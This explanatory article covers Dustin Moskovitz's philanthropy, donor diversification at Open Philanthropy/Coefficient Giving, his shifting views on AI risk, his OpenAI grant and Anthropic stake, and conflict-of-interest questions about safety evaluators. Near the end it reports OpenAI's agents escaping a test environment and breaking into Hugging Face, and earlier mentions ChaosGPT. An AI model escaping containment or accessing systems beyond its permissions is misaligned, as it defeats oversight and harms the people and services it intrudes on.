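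Having Sam Bankman-Fried (SBF) as a second donor had not protected Moskovitz from blame either. He wrote that outsiders saw him as "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'". One commenter argued that the FTX Future Fund had quickly paid for things that made EA and Open Philanthropy look bad, and that other new donors might also be less careful about the movement's reputation than Moskovitz was. The commenter did not expect EA to get both better publicity and more funders. Moskovitz conceded that spreading grants across funders reduces only some of the risks, "some of the time". He still wanted more funders because they would also share the work of making and defending decisions.

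Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy had helped create the problem. He had worked for years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, and then on Lightspeed Grants, which he meant to open to other donors. Open Philanthropy declined to fund either and, he said, discouraged him from working on them. About 14 months earlier, after six months of delays, it had told him it would fund none of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong, without ever asking what Lightspeed would cost.

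A commenter asked how more money from Open Philanthropy could make funding more diverse when Tallinn was already paying. Habryka said he had asked only for development and running costs, not for money to give away. He granted that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave those costs to Tallinn, and thought the discouragement from staff, much of it in casual conversation, had done more harm. Nobody from Open Philanthropy gave its side in the thread. Moskovitz said he was sorry if it had dissuaded Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost. Others spread the blame more widely. One said that senior people in EA had bet on two funders and discouraged earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), and regretted having done the same.

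### His power over Open Philanthropy

Moskovitz thought that more donors would also make Open Philanthropy more independent of him. He wrote that his "apparent power" came from the lack of other funding and "not from structural control". He did not have a controlling vote on Open Philanthropy's board, and would be happy to see the board grow or to leave it. In a footnote he added that the lack of other funding affected only the "weird" areas. In other areas, Open Philanthropy already worked with other donors, and as far as he knew he did not get in their way.

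Moskovitz's power surely came mostly from his money, since Open Philanthropy could not replace his funding by outvoting him. He and his wife also have a formal say through their seats on its boards.

Habryka doubted that new donors would solve this if they gave through the same adviser. He thought its staff would still weigh Moskovitz's reputation and preferences, even when advising another donor, and that the new donor's grants would reflect on Moskovitz because of the shared name. If a donor above roughly $200 million appeared, Habryka thought some staff should leave and set up a separate institution. Another commenter found this too pessimistic, and guessed that many think tanks had started with one funder and gradually earned their own reputation. Moskovitz wanted Good Ventures to be "one of the important donors instead of THE important donor", but said several separate organisations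 would suit him too.

### The other donors by 2026

Open Philanthropy chose to serve all its donors through one organization. In November 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million through it over two years, mostly to global health. It would now offer free advice to anyone wanting to donate significant amounts. Outside giving through the organization more than doubled in 2025, according to Berger, and its team for these donors grew from two people to ten. Tuna told Stanford PACS that this became possible as she and Moskovitz approached their target rate of giving, which left the staff freer to serve others.

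Some of the new money comes through shared funds. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced one in September to help poorer countries adapt to cuts in health aid, with backing from Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and a private donor. This is progress towards what Moskovitz wanted, but it hardly tests Habryka's objection, which concerned donors to unpopular work, where Moskovitz's reputation was most at risk. Most of the outside money in the Chronicle's figure went to global health.

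Good Ventures also remains the dominant funder, with outside donors supplying about a fifth of the total in 2025. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient Giving was on course to give away $2 billion in 2026, and that most of the $7 billion it had given so far came from Moskovitz and Tuna. In November, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced a further increase, which he attributed mainly to the couple's wish to spend faster. Of the new money, $2 billion is for malaria, and GiveWell will make those grants itself instead of only recommending them. Moskovitz had come to doubt that handing money to a regranter would relieve him of responsibility, yet he is now backing a very large transfer of this kind, though in a cause he has supported for years.

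Coefficient Giving has also begun paying for the sort of groundwork that Habryka said it once refused to fund. In September 2026 it invited proposals for "Launchpad Funds", new or growing funds that could each attract $100 million or more from other donors, and offered from $200,000 to more than $50 million to build them. These would be separate institutions of the kind Habryka had in mind, but the programme covers global health and wellbeing, not AI safety or the rationality community.

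The expected donors are mostly people who own shares in AI companies. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) anticipated tens of billions of dollars for EA causes, while the movement was still dealing with Bankman-Fried's fall. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic say they will give away 80% of their equity. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves. EA would have many more donors than it had in 2022. But if much of their wealth is in the same company's shares, a fall in that company's share price could shrink all their budgets at once.

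## AI risk, OpenAI and Anthropic

Moskovitz kept AI safety as a cause as he left others, but he had not always taken it seriously. He described how his views had changed in an October 2025 interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery, *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. He had stepped down as Asana's chief executive earlier that year, largely to concentrate on AI. While running the company, he had often disagreed with Open Philanthropy's program officers about AI but never had time to pursue his side of the argument.

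### From "sci-fi" to short timelines

Moskovitz began investing in AI in 2012, when he backed the research company Vicarious. Around the same time, he started donating in circles close to the EA community, where people were already worried about AI. His reaction was "That's sci-fi". He assumed that developers would keep a powerful system disconnected from the internet, guard it well and turn it off if something went wrong.

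He now calls that view "so dumb". Developers connected their models to the internet almost immediately, and he noticed that the most impressive demos had the fewest controls, because leaving out permissions is the easiest way to make a demo. He had also assumed that nobody would give an AI a destructive goal, but somebody then built ChaosGPT, a program instructed to destroy the world.

He was also wrong about the technology. Around the time of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, he thought language models couldn't do mathematics, would never scale and were "stochastic parrots" that repeated patterns in text without understanding it. He had made these assumptions specific enough to check, and when he revisited them, he found that they had failed.

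Failed predictions are a good reason to change one's mind, but these were about what AI could do, so they are mostly evidence about when powerful systems will arrive. Moskovitz's belief that such systems will be dangerous depends more on how carelessly people have used weaker ones. Someone could change their mind about the timing and still expect companies to become more careful as the stakes rise, but Moskovitz expects "something pretty bad" to happen first.

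Moskovitz describes himself as "pretty much a short timelines person", meaning he thinks AI able to transform the world may arrive within a few years. His timelines are "inclusive of short timelines", which he considers enough reason to act now, though he does not claim to know that such AI will arrive that soon. He puts a lot of weight on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, and does not think a bigger model will turn into superintelligence by itself.

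This change was well under way before the interview. In a forum comment after FTX's collapse, Moskovitz wrote that over about five years he had come to expect advanced AI sooner. He thought the foundation was underfunding work on existential risks, such as engineered pandemics and dangerous AI, "even without longtermism math". Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Because there could be so many of these people, longtermism can justify spending a great deal to prevent even an unlikely catastrophe. Moskovitz meant that the risk to people alive now, or soon to be born, was already large enough to justify more funding.

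In the comment, Moskovitz said he expected spending on these risks to rise because the FTX Future Fund had gone and Open Philanthropy had not spent its full theoretical budget the year before. He and Tuna had always made this decision together with two others. He gave no probability of catastrophe, so it is hard to say how much more funding his view would justify. Speaking to Smith in 2026, Berger remembered the early case for AI safety differently, as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". By the time of his comment, Moskovitz apparently no longer thought the probability was low enough to need that argument.

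### Disagreements within effective altruism

In a Stratechery interview with Moskovitz, Ben Thompson, who is critical of effective altruism, suggested that anyone who gives the movement millions enables all of it. Moskovitz answered that he funded particular organisations to do particular things, and that effective altruists disagree with one another about the questions Thompson was raising.

He gave pausing AI development as an example. Some effective altruists want a pause, but he called them "a particular subgroup" and said "I'm not on that letter", presumably meaning the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute published that letter, and *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that the couple have given the institute $1 million. His distinction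 between funding an organisation and endorsing everything it does therefore applies to his own giving, although in 2024 he had found that distinction hard to live with.

He also rejected the idea that safety requires one dominant AI. He said he certainly did not want a government to nationalise a single system that then suppresses its rivals, as critics often accuse effective altruists of wanting, and he doubted that many others did. He expected a world with several powerful AI developers, "multipolar if we survive", because none of the laboratories seemed to have much of a lead that others could not copy, and because better scaffolds would make weaker models more capable. He allowed one possible exception, in which a company such as Anthropic kept its next coding model to itself and used it to build something.

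His record on policy is less clear. Moskovitz acknowledged that his side had been involved in American restrictions on chip exports, which Thompson thought had damaged relations with China. He said most of Open Philanthropy's other efforts had "gotten nowhere", and joked about complaints of a patchwork of AI laws: "Can we have one first?" Berger was more positive in a 2024 blog post, quoted by Click2Houston (2025), where he wrote that without Open Philanthropy's grantees policymakers "would have been slower to act". Both may be right, since Moskovitz was talking about how many laws had passed and Berger about expertise and speed.

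### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

The couple gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was a little-known nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky joined its board that year and stayed until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). As OpenAI became a leading AI company, people on the EA Forum asked whether the grant had helped start the race that Moskovitz now fears.

Moskovitz thought the question rested on a misunderstanding. After going back to messages from 2016 and talking with Karnofsky, he put the probability that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. He thought the other early funders might also have given more instead.

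In his account of the board seat, Moskovitz remembered Sam Altman's attitude as less a plea for money than a friendly invitation: "hey would you like to join in on this?" He wrote that giving a seat to a major early funder is normal and that a new organisation usually gives up little by doing so. But a single board member may find it hard to steer an organisation that can offer a seat so casually. Moskovitz said Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He admitted that any board member's influence is hard to establish, and was unsure how much he could legally disclose.

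One critic on the forum accepted that OpenAI might have started anyway but doubted that it would have done well enough to attract $1 billion from Microsoft. The critic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough in *n* draws is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the grant pays for 30 more draws. How much those draws matter depends on how many OpenAI could already afford:

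| Other money available | Chance of a breakthrough without the grant | Chance with the grant | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.0% | 26.0 |
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 |
| $300 million | 95.1% | 96.4% | 1.3 |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

The critic accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to much more money. Moskovitz pointed out that the original funders, including Elon Musk, had in theory promised up to $1 billion. If OpenAI had access to the full amount, then under the critic's model the grant would have made almost no difference. But if the funders had delivered only a small part of it, the extra draws could have mattered a good deal.

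Moskovitz rejected the analogy altogether. He had watched many rounds of fundraising as a board member at Vicarious, which did only research for most of its life. Raising money there took "someone getting excited about the story" and smaller signs of progress, rather than a single winning ball. He also thought the critic had set the bar too high, because without the grant OpenAI would have needed to raise another $30 million at any valuation, which takes a much less impressive model than persuading Microsoft to invest $1 billion.

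This is a good argument that OpenAI would have survived without the grant, since a laboratory that can raise money on a promising story will probably still exist in two years. But Vicarious kept raising money without achieving what OpenAI did, so we can learn little from it about how quickly a breakthrough would have come. Moskovitz's list of alternatives also leaves out the possibility that OpenAI could have survived but run fewer or smaller experiments for a while.

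It is harder to judge whether the grant sped up OpenAI. The money may have slowed it by postponing the for-profit company and the much larger sums that commercial investors brought, or sped it up by paying for experiments that OpenAI would otherwise have put off. Moskovitz hoped that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating", and doubted that they had added to it, but he offered little evidence beyond his reading of the fundraising. Even a small change in timing could matter, since he said in 2025 that researchers had seen the release of GPT-2 as dangerous mainly for speeding up the race, as "the starting gun". Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board when it released GPT-2.

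### His investment in Anthropic

Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as OpenAI became more of a business, according to a New York Times story of 19 November 2026. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces much of the story on LessWrong. By then Moskovitz had also backed Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and became a non-voting board observer.

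In the Stratechery interview, Moskovitz worried that anyone who helps create AI capabilities may also be creating dangerous ones. This applies even to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because understanding models better can help people build stronger ones. He compared it to biological research that can produce either medicines or weapons. He and his colleagues discussed the problem often, and he said he didn't "feel super resolved on" it.

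He was more confident about a similar tension at Asana, which sells AI features and counts leading AI laboratories among its customers. He argued that it is best to "move a little slower in order to move fast", because a serious accident would frighten people away from AI and hurt both Asana and the laboratories. This is a stronger reason for all companies to slow down together than for one to do so alone, since that company would immediately lose ground to its rivals and may still suffer from their accidents. Moskovitz is aware of this problem, and said he had come to appreciate "Moloch", a nickname in these communities for competition that pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants.

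He and Tuna had given up their Anthropic shares before that interview. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Times that they transferred the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Levine declined to name the nonprofit. Coacci valued the stake at $500 million and described the recipient as a vehicle for reinvesting the returns.

The stake is now worth far more, but nobody close to the couple has given an exact figure. The Times put it at "billions". Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, wrote on social media in September that Good Ventures' foundation held the shares and that they were worth more than $7.7 billion. Two months later Levine still would not confirm who held them. Any figure also dates quickly, since Nolan reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November but closer to $1 trillion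 by 28 November. It seems clear that most of the gain came after the couple had given the shares away.

At the time of the listing, Moskovitz told the Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He warned that AI was moving too fast and said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He had already posted several times on social media about his worry that Anthropic, and AI in general, were advancing too quickly for society to control. The Times noted that he was distancing himself somewhat from the company, and referred to his role as a board observer in the past tense.

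Moskovitz's views had changed little since the previous autumn, when he also wanted AI companies to go slower, but this time he named Anthropic, on the day it was raising more than $80 billion. He still did not ask for a complete halt. More than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters did ask for one, but only for a single kind of research. They demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction, Nolan reported. That kind of research is close to the exception Moskovitz had made to his forecast of many competing developers.

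Anthropic disputes that it has abandoned its purpose. A spokesperson told Nolan that it wanted a "race to the top on safety", in which a careful company's commercial success pushes others to compete on safety too. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, replied in effect that the race is the danger, and said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Moskovitz's statement is much milder than Adler's, but closer to his position than to the company's. It is also awkward for an early investor, because even a safety-minded company adds a competitor to the race. Moskovitz was defending his motive for investing rather than the effect of the investment.

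### Do safety groups depend on Anthropic's success?

Giving the shares to a nonprofit removed one conflict of interest and may have created another. If the nonprofit spends its returns on AI safety, the people who scrutinise Anthropic will have more funding when Anthropic does well.

Bass made the harshest version of this charge. He argued that the shares made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio and that Good Ventures was by far the main funder of a network of safety organisations. He said METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, relied on that network for money and therefore could not afford for Anthropic to fail. Bass added that these funders also supported the Tarbell Center, which he said placed alarming articles about AI in major publications, so the same money paid for both the fear and the proposed solution. He called for Congress to investigate.

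Several of these steps are weak. Bass wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", but the chain he described runs through shares, a foundation and other organisations, with no payment from Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna were funding AI safety years before Anthropic existed, mostly out of their Facebook fortune. Coacci put their wealth at about $20 billion in late 2025, half of it already in the foundation. Even if the Anthropic shares became worthless, Moskovitz and Tuna could probably still support the same groups, though they might scale back their plans.

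Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made a stronger case against METR, one that did not depend on the donors' money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators such as METR work inside them, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Gyges replied that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with staff from some laboratories. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

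The couple's adviser, Open Philanthropy, also has close ties to Anthropic that selling shares would not loosen. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy for years, now works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz has thanked her for bringing Karnofsky to San Francisco for their first meeting. Another senior researcher announced the same move in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself.

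METR's conduct is the best evidence against the charge. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had publicly questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report. An evaluator that needed Anthropic's share price to keep rising would have had good reason to keep quiet about its doubts in the weeks before the listing. This doesn't prove that METR would be as frank about a finding that could ruin the company. But its largest potential backers have also said publicly that they want Anthropic to slow down, so METR has little to gain from flattering the company to please them.

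TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a more modest version of the worry about money. It argues that a fall in AI share prices would shrink safety budgets just when the checks were most needed. The article is about Redwood Research, a safety organisation to which Coefficient Giving awarded about $36.6 million in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

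New donors could make this worse. The pledge by Anthropic's co-founders was worth $112 billion at the offer price, the Associated Press reported, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Another problem, which TNW did not discuss, is that in the Redwood case a donor whose nonprofit owns Anthropic shares was indirectly helping to pay for an investigation of Anthropic's main rival.

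Berger answered the general suspicion by telling Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacked the personal stake that others had in the rivalry between the two companies. He also defended philanthropy's role, arguing that Redwood would not exist without it, that companies should not regulate themselves, and that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. These are good reasons for someone other than the companies to fund safety research, but they do not explain why that funder should hold billions of dollars in one company's shares. The nonprofit could reduce the problem by selling the shares and investing more widely, but as long as the couple decline to name the nonprofit, outsiders cannot easily check whether it has done so.
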